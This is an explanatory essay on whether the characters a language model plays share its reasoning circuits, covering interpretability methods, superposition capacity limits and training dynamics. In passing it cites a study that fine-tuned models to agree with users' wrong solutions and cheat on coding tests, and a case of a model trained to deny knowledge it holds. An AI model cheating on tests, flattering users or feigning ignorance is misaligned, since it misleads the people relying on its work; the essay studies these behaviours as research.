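# Whether the characters a language model plays share its reasoning circuits or have their own

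## The question and what each answer predicts

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Much of that text records people talking, arguing and telling stories, so a network that predicts it well can also write in the manner of many different speakers. Researchers call each such character a persona. The pirate in a sea story is a persona, and so is the assistant that answers in a chat window. Researchers don't yet know how much of the network these personas share. When a model plans a route as a pirate and then plans the same route as the assistant, it may use the same parts of the network both times, or training may have given one persona parts that only it uses.

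The answer matters for safety. If the characters share reasoning circuits, a harmful character can plan as well as the assistant, and training that makes the assistant kinder won't necessarily make the harmful character any less able. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) points out that once a model can act on the world through tools such as email, it is little comfort that the harmful agent is only a role.

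### How one network speaks as many characters

Training a language model produces a fixed set of numbers, called weights. Shanahan and colleagues explain that developers can turn the trained model into a chat assistant by placing a hidden preamble before the user's message. The preamble describes a helpful speaker and may include sample dialogue. The model continues this text as it would any other, and the most likely continuation is what such a speaker would write. If the preamble describes a pirate instead, the most likely continuation changes but the weights stay the same.

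Two characters can even appear in the same paragraph. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues more broadly that later training refines one of the many characters a network already models. It gives the example of a short story in which Linda asks David for a reference and David, who wants the same job, writes her a lukewarm one. To continue the story well, the network has to keep track of what each of them wants and knows.

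The text so far narrows the range of characters a model could be playing, and the network writes from whatever range is left rather than from a finished persona stored inside it. Shanahan and colleagues compare this to a game of twenty questions in which the model says it has thought of an object. If you regenerate the final answer, the model may name a different object that is also consistent with every earlier reply, because it never settled on one.

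All personas share everything in the trivial sense that they run on the same weights. The question is which of those weights the model relies on when a particular character speaks.

### What a transformer consists of

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which stack many similar layers. The weights stay the same from prompt to prompt, so a persona prompt works by changing the activations, which are the numbers the network computes from the weights and the current text.

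For each token the network keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe it as a shared channel that every part of the network reads from and writes to. Leaving out some rescaling, each layer does this:

stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + MLP output

The attention output is the sum of the outputs of several attention heads. For each token, a head computes how much weight to give the other tokens available to it and copies information from them according to those weights. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block transforms each token's stream separately and often supplies stored facts. Because every part adds its contribution, the stream at any depth equals the input plus everything that earlier parts have added. A researcher can therefore remove or replace one contribution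 and see how the model's final output changes.

A circuit is a set of these parts, with the connections between them, that together carry out a computation. The parts may be whole components (heads and MLP blocks) or features, which are directions in the activations that represent something recognisable. Researchers turned to features because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. To find the circuit for a capability, they collect questions that require it and look for a small set of components that reproduces the model's performance on them. If they find a circuit using the assistant's answers, they still have to check whether the pirate uses it too.

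### How researchers test a circuit

The bluntest test is ablation, which replaces a component's output with zeros, or with its average over many inputs, to see which behaviour suffers. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain that when a model completes "The Colosseum is in", its activations reflect the landmark, but also that the sentence is in English and states a fact about a place. Ablation can destroy any of this information.

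Activation patching is more selective. The researcher picks two prompts that differ in one respect, runs the model on one and saves its activations, then runs it on the other while overwriting some activations with the saved ones. If the second prompt is "The Colosseum is in", patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that handle the landmark. Patching in activations from the Italian version of the Colosseum sentence locates the parts that track the language, and may miss the parts that recall the fact, because both runs use them. This method suits personas well because the researcher can give the model the same routing problem as a pirate and as the assistant, then use patching to locate the parts that depend on the character.

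The direction of the patch matters too. Copying activations from a good run into a bad one shows which parts are sufficient to restore a behaviour, while copying them the other way shows which parts the behaviour needs. If either of two heads can do a job alone, patching bad activations into just one changes nothing, and a careless researcher may conclude that the head is idle. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns of the converse error, in which researchers patch a set of components, see the output change, and claim to have found the only mechanism when other pathways might have the same effect.

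Networks also compensate for damage. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which do little until another head fails and then take over part of its work. In one study, the compensation was about 0.7 of the lost effect. If a backup head takes over when the model plays the assistant but not when it plays the pirate, the same damage will hurt only the pirate's performance, and a head that both characters use will seem specific to the pirate.

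Three other tools read or change the activations without damaging the model. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read a fact from the activations, such as whether a statement is true. It can show that the information is present, but an intervention is needed to show that the model uses it. A sparse autoencoder splits activations into many features, of which only a few are active at once. Barez and colleagues report that two autoencoders trained on the same data with different random starting points can recover substantially different features, and that a general feature sometimes fails to activate because a more specific one has absorbed its direction. A "route planning" feature could vanish under the pirate prompt for that reason alone. Steering adds a feature or direction to the activations and tests whether behaviour changes.

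### What it would mean for a persona to own something

Researchers can test whether personas share a mechanism by ablating it and measuring how far each persona's score on a task falls. If the score falls for every persona that could do the task, the mechanism is shared. If it falls for only one, the mechanism is specific to that persona.

If an ablation harms the pirate's planning but not the assistant's, that result alone is weak evidence that they use separate circuits. The pirate might have been barely solving the routing problems while the assistant solved them easily, in which case mild damage to a shared mechanism could make the pirate fail without lowering the assistant's score. Neuropsychologists face the same difficulty with brain injuries, so they look for a double dissociation, in which one injury impairs one ability but not another, and a second injury does the reverse. For personas,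 that means finding one ablation that harms only the pirate's planning and another that harms only the assistant's.

The answer may also differ between a character's traits and its capabilities. A trait is a regularity in what a character tends to say or choose, such as a tone, a taste or a value. A capability is something the model can get right or wrong while speaking as that character. If the character is a pirate, its diction is a trait, and its ability to plan a route around a reef is a capability, which we can score by checking the route and ignoring the diction. Some parts of the network might serve only the pirate's diction, so that ablating them removes it, but the pirate could still plan with the same circuits as every other character. We can therefore conclude very little about capabilities from evidence about traits, and most of what researchers have measured so far concerns traits.

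*A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026) provides some behavioural evidence from Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Persona steering changed how well the models followed instructions at every size, but it disturbed reasoning less in the larger models. This result fits the idea that large models use the same reasoning circuits for every character. But test scores alone cannot establish that, because two characters with separate copies of the same circuits would also score alike.

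Low scores can also mislead, because a character may fail at a task even when the network has everything it needs to succeed. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that models Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the network to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, and it learns to switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. Bob really doesn't know who won, but the network still contains that information.

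### Three hypotheses

The Alice and Bob case suggests a selection hypothesis, which lies between full sharing and ownership. On the full-sharing hypothesis, all personas use the same mechanisms in the same way, and a persona prompt is just more text for those mechanisms to process. On the ownership hypothesis, training gives at least some personas mechanisms that others do not use. On the selection hypothesis, personas share a common core of mechanisms, and a persona-dependent part of the computation controls what goes into the core and whether its results appear in the output.

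| Hypothesis | Ablate the circuit one persona uses for a skill | Apply a probe trained under one persona to another | Teach a skill under one persona, test under others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sharing | All personas lose the skill, by similar amounts | It reads about as well as before | The skill appears everywhere |
| Ownership | That persona loses the skill and the others keep it | It does no better than the resemblance between the two personas' answers would allow | The skill stays where it was taught |
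| Shared core with selection | Damage to the core hurts everyone; damage to the selecting part stops one persona from using an intact skill | It transfers for steps inside the core, and partly or not at all for what selection alters | Other personas have the skill but may not use it until something prompts them |

The ablation column can be misread, because damaging the part that selects the pirate harms only the pirate, just as damaging the pirate's own planning circuits, if it had any, would. To tell the two apart, one has to damage the parts that do the assistant's planning and then test the pirate. The pirate's planning will get worse too if the characters share those parts, and will be unaffected if the pirate has its own.

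When a probe trained on one character also works on another, it is hard to know how much of that transfer to expect just because the characters are similar. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) addressed this by testing a probe on a character whose preferences differed from the assistant's. They had Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, choose between pairs of tasks, and estimated from its choices how much it favoured each task. They then trained a probe to predict those values from the model's activations as the default assistant. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the assistant's preferences at about 0.87. Next they prompted the model to play an evil character, whose preferences ran slightly against the assistant's (a correlation of −0.146). A probe that had learned only what the assistant likes should have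 predicted the evil character's preferences badly, but its predictions correlated with them at +0.243.

That rules out fully separate preference representations, though 0.243 is a weak correlation, and the probes also leaned towards whichever persona they were trained on. The steering result is stronger evidence. Pushing activations along the assistant's direction for one task, and against it for the other, moved the chance of choosing the favoured task from about 0.05 to about 0.95 on average across six personas. These results best fit shared representations with some persona-dependent adjustment. But preferences are traits, so the results are not enough to support a theory of planning.

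A probe that fails to transfer is harder to interpret than one that succeeds. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) trained a truth probe on plain text and applied it to text in chat format. In Llama 3.3 70B, the probe ranked true statements above false ones very well at layer 56 (0.92, where 0.5 is chance) but did no better than chance at layers 24 to 30. Someone who looked only at the middle layers might have concluded that the chat persona represents truth elsewhere, when only the format had changed.

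The training test has the most direct evidence, though again mostly about habits. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned (trained further, on narrow examples) two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, under 15 different system prompts, the standing instructions that set up a character. They taught four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, agreeing with users' wrong solutions, and cheating on coding tests. For each of the 120 resulting models, they measured how narrowly the behaviour had generalised by subtracting its average rate under the other prompts from its rate under the training prompt.

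Behaviours taught under a prompt close to the default assistant tended to spread, and those taught under a distant character tended not to, so neither full sharing nor full ownership describes the results. The researchers measured closeness by comparing average activations before any fine-tuning, and greater distance correlated with narrower spread, at 0.72 in Qwen and 0.59 in Llama. For the goblin and cheating behaviours, they then patched activations from the original model into the fine-tuned ones. Behaviours that had stayed narrow depended more on activations at the system prompt, which describes the character, while those that had spread depended more on activations at the tokens that open every assistant reply.

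This looks more like selection among shared circuits than ownership of separate ones, since the confined behaviours depend on how the network reads the prompt. The evidence is not decisive, because a mechanism owned by one persona might also need the prompt to activate it. Every persona could already mention goblins before training, so the experiment shows where a habit gets expressed but leaves open whether a new ability can belong to one character. To test that, researchers would have to teach the model something it could not do at all, then find out whether the other personas cannot do it or simply don't.

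## How many separate circuits fit in one network

One argument that a language model's characters share reasoning circuits is based on the model's limited size. The model has a fixed number of weights but can play a great many characters, so it would run out of room if each character had its own circuits for planning. Whether this follows depends on how many separate circuits a network of a given size can hold. That number is larger than the neuron count would suggest, but far smaller than the number of features the same network can store.

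### Why features can overlap

A layer with D dimensions has room for only D directions at right angles to one another. If the layer represents more features than that, some of their directions must overlap, and researchers call this arrangement superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, review the toy models that Elhage and colleagues used to study it in 2022. In those models the hidden vector h is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature:

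h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + ...

To read feature 1, take the dot product of h with w₁. If w₁ has length 1, the result is

f₁ + f₂(w₁·w₂) + f₃(w₁·w₃) + ...

The first term is the signal and the rest is interference. A feature with value zero adds none, so the total interference depends mostly on how many features are active at once, and much less on how many the layer stores.

The smallest case has two features in one dimension, one pointing up and one pointing down, so that h = f₁ − f₂. Suppose f₁ is 0.8 and f₂ is 0. A ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, gives 0.8 when applied to h and 0 when applied to −h, and both readings are right. If f₁ is 0.8 and f₂ is 0.5, the readings are 0.3 and 0, and both are wrong. But if each feature is independently active on 1% of inputs, both are active on only one input in 10,000. Shi and colleagues note that as features become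 rarer, a ReLU recovers almost all the variation in both, while a purely linear reading misses at least half of it.

In a layer with many dimensions, the overlaps between features can be slight. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) finds that k active features with random directions produce interference of about √(k/D) in a layer of D dimensions. With 10,000 dimensions and 100 active features, that is 0.1 against a signal of 1. The paper also calculates how wide a layer must be to support a whole family of readings, such as whether both features in a pair are on, for every possible pair. When only a tiny share of the m features is active, the required width grows as k log m, with a multiplier between 2 and 16. The multiplier depends on how well the network sets its thresholds and on whether the expected number of errors must vanish or all the answers need only probably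 be right. Two estimates of how much fits can therefore differ eightfold without contradicting each other.

Those figures are for reading a stored vector, with a separate output unit for each answer. Computing new features takes more neurons. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) shows that a network can compute m′ logical functions, such as pairwise ANDs, with roughly √m′ neurons, whereas log m′ can be enough to store the answers. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) gives a way to compute every pairwise AND of m features with about m^(2/3) neurons. For 1,000 features, that means 499,500 functions from something like 100 neurons, leaving out the logarithmic factors, which are not small. A network can therefore compute more functions than it has neurons, but the number of weights in Adler and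 Shavit's construction still grows roughly in proportion to the number of functions.

### Packing small networks into a large one

A planning circuit is more complicated than an AND and probably needs several layers, each working on the results of the one before. In 2024 interpretability researchers sketched a way to fit arbitrary small networks into one large network. They had miscalculated how errors grow over several layers, and in 2025 they published a corrected version with a different arrangement of neurons. The main conclusion, that the number of small networks that fit depends on their parameters, did not change.

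Suppose a large network with D neurons per layer contains T small networks, or circuits, each with d neurons per layer. Td is greater than D, so the circuits can't all have their own neurons. Only z of the circuits are active on any given input.

The construction first divides each large layer into d blocks of D/d neurons. The first neuron of every circuit goes in the first block, the second neuron in the second block, and so on. Neurons in the same circuit tend to fire together, so they are put in separate blocks to keep them from sharing neurons in the large layer.

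Each small neuron gets S large neurons in its block (six in the experiment described below), and each large neuron carries a copy of the small neuron's value. The assignment ensures that two circuits never share more than one neuron in a block. The next layer recovers the value by averaging the copies, so if another circuit corrupts one, the others limit the error.

The large network's weight matrix is the sum of T matrices, one for each circuit. Each matrix takes its circuit's averaged values, multiplies them by the circuit's own weights and sends the results to the right neurons in the next layer. The assignment of circuits to neurons changes from layer to layer, so that a circuit doesn't keep sharing neurons with the same other circuits.

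Finally, the construction relies on the flat part of the ReLU. An inactive circuit gives its neurons inputs at or below zero. As long as the noise is too small to push those inputs above zero, the neurons output zero and the noise goes no further. The construction only works for circuits that can tolerate a little noise while they are off.

Two kinds of noise matter. An active circuit's values leak into inactive circuits that share its neurons, and the size of this leak, relative to the signal, is about √(zd/D). The weights of inactive circuits are also still there in the sum, so the leaked noise flows back into the active circuits one layer later, multiplied by about √(Td/D). From the second layer on, then, the typical noise in an active circuit is

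√(zd/D) × √(Td/D) = √(zT) × d/D

and it grows with the square root of the depth. The signal stays on top only if T is well below D²/(zd²). If every circuit has to work on every input, the requirement is stricter:

T must stay below about D²/(z²d²), up to logarithmic factors.

Each layer of a small network has d² weights and each layer of the large one has D², so the large matrix has as many entries as D²/d² small ones. No arrangement could fit many more small networks, because the weights limit how much information the large network can hold.

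### A worked example, and a test

Take a large network of width 10,000 and circuits of width 10.

| Way of counting | Circuits that fit |
|---|---|
| A separate neuron for every circuit neuron, D/d | 1,000 |
| Parameters alone, (D/d)² | 1,000,000 |
| Worst-case bound with 1 active circuit | about 88,000 |
| Worst-case bound with 3 active circuits | about 12,000 |
| Worst-case bound with 10 active circuits | about 1,400 |
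| Range that worked in a hand-coded test, T(d/D)² below 0.004 | 4,000 |

No working network could reach the ceiling of a million circuits. At that number the two noise factors are 0.032 and 31.6, which multiply to 1, so the noise is as large as the signal even with one circuit active. The three worst-case rows restore the logarithm by solving z²T ln T × (d/D)² = 1. The theory doesn't supply the constant factor, and setting it to 1 is generous. Still, the rows show that the number of circuits that fit depends heavily on z. With ten circuits active, most of the advantage over neuron counting is gone.

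The last row comes from an experiment in which the same researchers set a network's weights by hand. The network had 1,000 neurons per layer and held 557 circuits of width 4, compared with the 250 that would fit if no two circuits shared a neuron. Each circuit rotated a pair of numbers by a fixed angle at every layer, as long as its "on" signal was set to 1. This signal took up two of the circuit's four neurons. The researchers had to add it because a plain rotation passes noise to the next layer without reducing it.

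With one circuit active, the average circuit beat a trivial guess on the first four of five rotations, and all 557 beat it on the first two. With two active, the first rotation was the only one on which all 557 beat the guess, and with three, at least one circuit failed to beat it even on the first. The errors also grew faster than the theory predicted. Once the noise was large enough to switch on neurons that should have been off, those neurons let in more noise, which switched on more neurons.

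One of the researchers later commented that the framework does work when T(d/D)² is below 0.004, but that this leaves little room for superposition in a network small enough to run on a laptop. With D = 1,000 and d = 4, the limit is 250 circuits, the same number that neuron counting gives. The 557 circuits in the experiment give a value of 0.0089, more than twice the threshold. Under this rule, superposition fits more circuits than neuron counting only when D/d exceeds 250. At width 10,000 with circuits of width 10, the ratio is 1,000, so 4,000 circuits fit, four times as many as neuron counting gives. At width 100,000 with circuits of the same width, the gain would be fortyfold, if the same threshold holds in networks a hundred times wider than the one tested.

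Real models may not come near these limits. One of the researchers reports very early results from splitting the weights of GPT-2 Small, an old and small language model, into independent parts. A layer rarely had more parts than neurons. If that holds for modern models, they have spare room, so a lack of room can't explain any circuits their characters share.

### What copies would cost

In the formula, noise rises more with z, the number of circuits active at the same time, than with T, the total number of circuits. A model mostly plays one character at a time, so if the pirate and the assistant each had a planning circuit, the two would seldom run on the same token. The second planner would therefore increase T but rarely z. Superposition reduces the capacity needed for separate circuits as well as shared ones, so limited capacity is a weaker argument for sharing than it first appears.

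But two things make separate planners harder to fit. In a story like the one about Linda and David, the model has to keep track of two people's plans at once, so two planners might well be running at the same time. The planners would also be similar. The construction assumes that the weights of different circuits are unrelated, so that their errors tend to cancel, whereas errors from similar circuits can add up. The rotation circuits already broke this assumption because they shared part of their weights, so the researchers had to split each circuit's weights into the average over all circuits and a remainder, and embed the two parts differently. The weights of a hundred copies of one planner would be nearly all average and very little remainder, which is close to having a single shared planner.

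Giving each character its own copy of a circuit also takes many more parameters than sharing one. As a rough illustration, not taken from any published source, suppose N characters need a planning circuit of P parameters. Separate circuits take N × P parameters. A shared circuit, with a small selector of s parameters to adapt it to each character, takes P + N × s. With 100 characters, a circuit of a million parameters and selectors of 1,000, separate circuits take 100 million parameters and sharing takes 1.1 million. Superposition doesn't change that ratio, because its limit also depends on the number of parameters.

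In the worked example, suppose planning takes 50 of the small circuits. A hundred characters with their own planners would need 5,000 circuits, which exceeds the limit of 4,000 even without counting those needed for other abilities, such as grammar. If the characters shared one planner, with one extra circuit per character as a selector, they would need only 150. But if only two characters had their own planners, they would need 100 circuits, or 2.5% of the limit. Capacity therefore rules out a network in which every character has its own reasoning circuits, but is almost no obstacle to one in which a single character does. The default assistant is an obvious candidate, because post-training mostly concerns that character. Whether training would ever build a second planner when one is already available depends on gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights.

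Sharing most of a planner takes much less capacity than giving each character a separate one. If the 100 characters shared 99% of the planner and each had its own version of the remaining 1%, the total would be 0.99P + 100 × 0.01P, or about 2P. The network therefore has room for small adjustments to a common planner for every character.

### Whether training finds such arrangements

Nobody trained the packed networks above, but an older result shows that separate models can survive in the same weights during training. In 2019, Cheung and colleagues gave each model a random key, a list of +1s and −1s, and multiplied a layer's inputs by the key before applying the weights. What the layer learns under one key comes out as something like noise under another, so training a new model does limited damage to the old ones. A system prompt could in principle work like a key, but they supplied the keys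 themselves, and a language model would have to learn to make its own.

Training often produces a different arrangement from the one theory proposed. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a network with one layer of 1,000 neurons to output the AND of every pair of 100 inputs, three of which were active at a time. Theoretical solutions connect each neuron to only a few inputs, but in the trained network every neuron had a sizeable weight on every input, usually about 0.1 or −0.25, in no discernible pattern.

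This works because, for any two inputs, the neurons fall into four groups: one with the positive weight on both inputs, one with the negative weight on both, and two with one of each. Adding the outputs of the first two groups and subtracting those of the mixed groups gives approximately the AND. Every neuron therefore helps to compute all 4,950 ANDs. Even when there were enough neurons to give each pair its own, training spread the computation over all of them. Newgas estimates that this dense solution has lower error than the sparse one when few inputs are active, because each answer averages over many more neurons. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, also favours spreading.

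This is only limited evidence about how many circuits a network can hold, because Newgas restricted the number of neurons but not the number of output weights, and the bound on separate circuits concerns weights.

Results on another toy task have been more disputed, as *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) summarises. A network with 50 neurons has to apply a ReLU to each of 100 rarely active inputs, and it seemed to do better than 50 neurons should allow. Bhagat and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the gain to an unintended feature of the set-up, which mixed the inputs together in the target outputs. When they removed the mixing, the gain vanished. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, then changed the training loss. With the usual squared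 error, the network learned half the functions perfectly and ignored the others. With the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors much more heavily, it learned all 100 about equally well, giving each a code of five to seven neurons that overlapped with the codes of others. Codes they designed by hand had a loss only 1.1 to 1.2 times that of the trained network.

So training can find overlapping circuits, but whether it does depends on which errors it penalises. Language models train on neither of these objectives, and it isn't clear which one their own objective resembles more. Networks can also mix strategies. *Computation in Superposition* reports that a six-neuron network trained to memorise the names of eight athletes used some neurons in overlapping codes. Other neurons gave each first name a score and its surname the opposite score, so that correct pairs cancelled to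 zero. That method handles any number of names with two neurons, without superposition, as long as no two people share a first name or surname.

All these trained networks have a single layer of ReLU neurons. In the packing construction, the worst noise arrives only in the second layer, so the problem that limits how many multi-step circuits fit doesn't occur in them. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* mentions the closest thing to evidence from real models, which is that perturbing the activations of large language models gave signs of error correction for individual features. A network that packs deep circuits would need some form of error correction, but a network could also correct errors for other reasons.

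Overlap also makes ablation results harder to interpret. In the worked example, with 4,000 circuits and six copies of every neuron, each large neuron serves 24 circuits on average, and in Newgas's network each neuron serves every output. If the pirate and the assistant had separate planners packed this way, switching off a whole MLP block would impair both characters, just as it would if they shared one planner. To find separate planners, researchers would have to remove only the directions or weights that one planner uses and leave the rest of each neuron's function intact. Ablating whole heads and blocks can show that two characters depend on the same components, but not that they use them for the same computation.

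## Why training tends to favour shared pathways

Training won't necessarily produce a second planner in a network that has room for one. It starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps, each of which slightly reduces the loss, the network's error on its training data. Many different networks fit the same data equally well, and some share more pathways than others. For a simplified kind of network, Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, worked out which of these solutions training tends to reach. They found that weights used in many contexts change faster than weights used in few, and once the faster ones have removed the error, there is almost none left to drive changes in the slower ones.

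### A linear network with switches

A deep linear network has no ReLUs, so each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. This makes its training simple enough to analyse with equations, but it can't treat the same input differently in different contexts. Saxe and colleagues add gates, which are switches that turn layers and connections on or off for each input:

activity of a layer = its gate × the sum, over incoming connections, of (connection's gate × its weights × activity of the layer it comes from)

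Once the gates are set, the rest of the network is linear. ReLU neurons also switch on or off depending on the input, but a ReLU network learns when its neurons switch on, whereas Saxe and colleagues set the gates by hand. They compared the two kinds of network on exclusive-or, which no purely linear network can solve. A gated network with one pathway for each of the four possible inputs solved it, and its loss fell along nearly the same curve as an ordinary ReLU network's.

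Their main task has M input domains and M output domains. On each example, the network has to carry information from one input domain to one output domain, so there are M² possible routes, and the correct mapping is the same on all of them. For personas, each input domain can be treated as a character and each output domain as a kind of task. Every character has its own input weights and every task its own output weights. In the middle, the routes can all share the same weights or each have their own.

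### How the shared pathway gets ahead

Gradient descent updates a set of weights by summing the gradients from every path through them. If training examples of a pirate character and of the assistant push the same weights in the same direction, their updates add up. Weights used only for the pirate are updated only on examples where the pirate speaks.

Suppose training covers all M² routes, and P of them run through each set of middle weights. Saxe and colleagues reduce the whole training process to two equations:

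τ dB₁/dt = (√P / M²) × B₁B₂ × (S − B₁²B₂D)

τ dB₂/dt = (P / M²) × B₁² × (S − B₁²B₂D)

The equations describe one pattern in the data at a time. B₁ is how strongly the input and output weights each carry that pattern, and B₂ is how strongly the middle weights carry it. S measures how strongly the pattern links inputs to outputs, D measures how much the inputs vary along it, and τ sets the time scale. The bracket is the remaining error, which reaches zero when B₁²B₂ equals S/D. The term before the bracket is the combined strength of the other layers, so a weak pathway learns slowly at first and speeds up as it grows.

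P appears only in the first factor. With ten characters and ten tasks, M² is 100. If every route has its own middle weights, P is 1 and the first factor is 0.01 for both the middle weights and the others. If all the routes share their middle weights, P is 100, and the first factor is 1 for the middle weights and 0.1 for the others. At equal strengths, shared middle weights therefore learn 100 times as fast as separate ones.

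A smaller example, with made-up numbers, shows what happens when both arrangements exist in one network. Ten characters speak equally often and all have to apply the same rule, which takes a pathway of strength 1. Each can use a shared pathway of strength u together with a private one of strength v. A pathway is two weights in a row, and its strength is their product. All the weights start at 0.1, so every pathway starts at 0.01. Then

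du/dt = 2u × (1 − u − v)

dv/dt = (1/10) × 2v × (1 − u − v)

A private pathway learns a tenth as fast as the shared one because its character speaks only a tenth of the time. Both kinds stop learning when u + v reaches 1. By then the shared pathway has grown 98-fold and each private one only about 1.6-fold (the tenth root of 98).

| Case | Final strength of the shared pathway | Final strength of each private pathway |
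|---|---|---|
| 2 characters, weights start at 0.1 | 0.905 | 0.095 |
| 10 characters, weights start at 0.1 | 0.984 | 0.016 |
| 100 characters, weights start at 0.1 | 0.990 | 0.010 |
| 10 characters, weights start at 0.6 | 0.620 | 0.380 |

Even with only two characters, the shared pathway ends up doing about nine tenths of the computation. The private pathways stay close to their starting values rather than disappearing, because nothing in these equations shrinks them.

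### How much training it takes, and from what starting point

Saxe and colleagues trained networks on only some of the routes, pairing each input domain with K of the M output domains, and tested them on the rest. A network can get an untrained route right only if the two ends of the route already use a common representation, so success on these routes is evidence of sharing. In simulations with ten domains on each side, the error on untrained routes was large when K was small. Sharing had a smaller speed advantage when fewer routes were trained. Shared solutions dominated reliably once training covered about 40% of the routes.

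They then used real images: handwritten digits from MNIST and small photographs from CIFAR-10. They made the input domains by rotating the images or shuffling their pixels, and the output domains by shuffling the labels. With 40 or 100 domains on each side, this gave 1,600 or 10,000 tasks. Accuracy on untrained routes again caught up with accuracy on trained ones at about 40%. In MNIST networks with leaky ReLUs, which let a little negative input through, it caught up at about 25%.

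If characters behave like these domains, a model could plan as a pirate even if its training text contained no examples of pirates planning, as long as the text covered enough other pairs of characters and skills. It is hard to know what share of such pairs a pre-training corpus covers. The experiments also made sharing easy, because every route ran through one hidden layer that was always active. A language model, by contrast, has to learn that two characters face the same problem.

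The size of the initial weights also matters. Saxe and colleagues found that networks with small and large initial weights all learned the trained routes well, but only those with small initial weights could handle untrained routes. A wide network with large random weights can fit its training data while hardly changing those weights, because its random connections already provide enough features to fit the data. Researchers call this the lazy regime. Each domain's inputs pass through different random weights, so the same item starts with a different internal representation in each domain, and these representations stay different during training. The last row of the table gives a rough illustration, in which each private pathway starts with 0.36 of the strength it needs, so training has little left to add and the shared pathway has no time to become stronger than the private ones.

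Initial weights have a related effect in transformers. *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that, on tasks that combine simple operations, the scale of the initial weights determined whether models learned the operations themselves or memorised the combinations they had seen. *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2025) reports that small initial weights with strong weight decay consistently did better than large ones with weak weight decay across several compositional tasks and data sizes. These experiments tested reuse across combinations of operations rather than across characters, but both kinds of reuse depend on the model learning what the cases have in common.

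### Networks that learn their own switches

Saxe and colleagues chose the gates, which left open which gates a network would learn. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) studied this in small ReLU networks in *Make Haste Slowly*. They began with a task that had two possible solutions, and compared the ReLU network with a gated network for each solution. The ReLU network's loss followed the curve of whichever gated network learned faster. As they varied the task, the ReLU network switched from one solution to the other at about the point the theory predicted.

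Jarvis and colleagues' main task is closer to personas. The network receives an item and a context and has to list the item's properties, some of which hold in every context and others in only one. With three contexts, the network learned a common pathway that was always on and three others that were each on in two contexts, rather than a specialist pathway for each context. So none of its neurons was specific to a single context. They proved that no other gating available to the network would have learned faster.

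Pathways that each serve two contexts can together produce an answer that belongs to only one. Suppose a network plays a pirate, an assistant and a poet, and has to mention treasure only as the pirate. If the pirate–assistant and pirate–poet pathways each output +1 and the assistant–poet pathway outputs −1, the pirate gets 1 + 1 = 2, while the assistant and the poet each get 1 − 1 = 0.

The pattern continued with four and five contexts, with C contexts producing C pathways that each served C − 1 of them. When Jarvis and colleagues added a second hidden layer, all contexts shared the entire first layer and the second layer did the switching. If a network handled 100 characters with pathways that each served all but one context, each pathway would serve 99 characters. Disabling one pathway would harm every character except one, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the unharmed character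 had its own machinery.

These networks were tiny, however, and every context appeared equally often. Characters in a training corpus don't.

### Characters that appear rarely

If the race argument is right, rare characters are the least likely to have their own mechanisms. The private pathway of a character that speaks one time in a thousand learns at a thousandth of the shared pathway's speed. The shared pathway will learn any rules the character has in common with the others long before the private one grows noticeably.

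But the circuit that learns fastest isn't always the one that lasts. Some networks first memorise their training examples, getting all of them right and nearly all new ones wrong, and much later become accurate on new examples too. Researchers call this grokking. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain it through weight decay, the penalty on large weights:

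total loss = prediction loss + (α/2) × (sum of the squared weights)

A circuit is efficient if it can give the right answer a high score with small weights. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, gradually moves weight from inefficient circuits to efficient ones, even when both already answer every training example correctly.

Which circuit is more efficient depends on the amount of training data. A general circuit for addition already gets new sums right, so it needs no extra weight for another training example. A memorising circuit needs more weight to store each new example, so the general circuit becomes more efficient once the number of examples exceeds some critical number.

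Varma and colleagues tested this in one-layer transformers trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. They trained some networks on random answers, which can only be memorised. As the number of examples rose, these networks needed larger weights to reach a given score. Networks that used the general method needed weights of about the same size however many examples they saw.

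They also trained networks on all the sums until they generalised perfectly, then continued training on a small subset. When the subset was small enough, accuracy on the other sums fell to nearly zero. The subset size at which this happened barely depended on the strength of the weight decay. The theory predicts this, because changing the strength doesn't change which circuit needs smaller weights. They found similar collapses in other arithmetic tasks.

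A character's rarity in training is, on its own, a poor reason to expect it to have separate planning circuits. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that a general planning circuit takes as much weight as memorising 1,000 routes, and the pirate has only 200. If only the pirate used the circuit, memorising its routes would take less weight. But the assistant and the other characters already need the circuit, so the pirate only needs a link to it. If that link takes as much weight as 20 memorised routes, using the shared circuit takes less weight than memorising for any pirate with more than 20 routes. With fewer than 20, the pirate would have some weights of its own, but they would store particular routes and wouldn't help it plan a new one.

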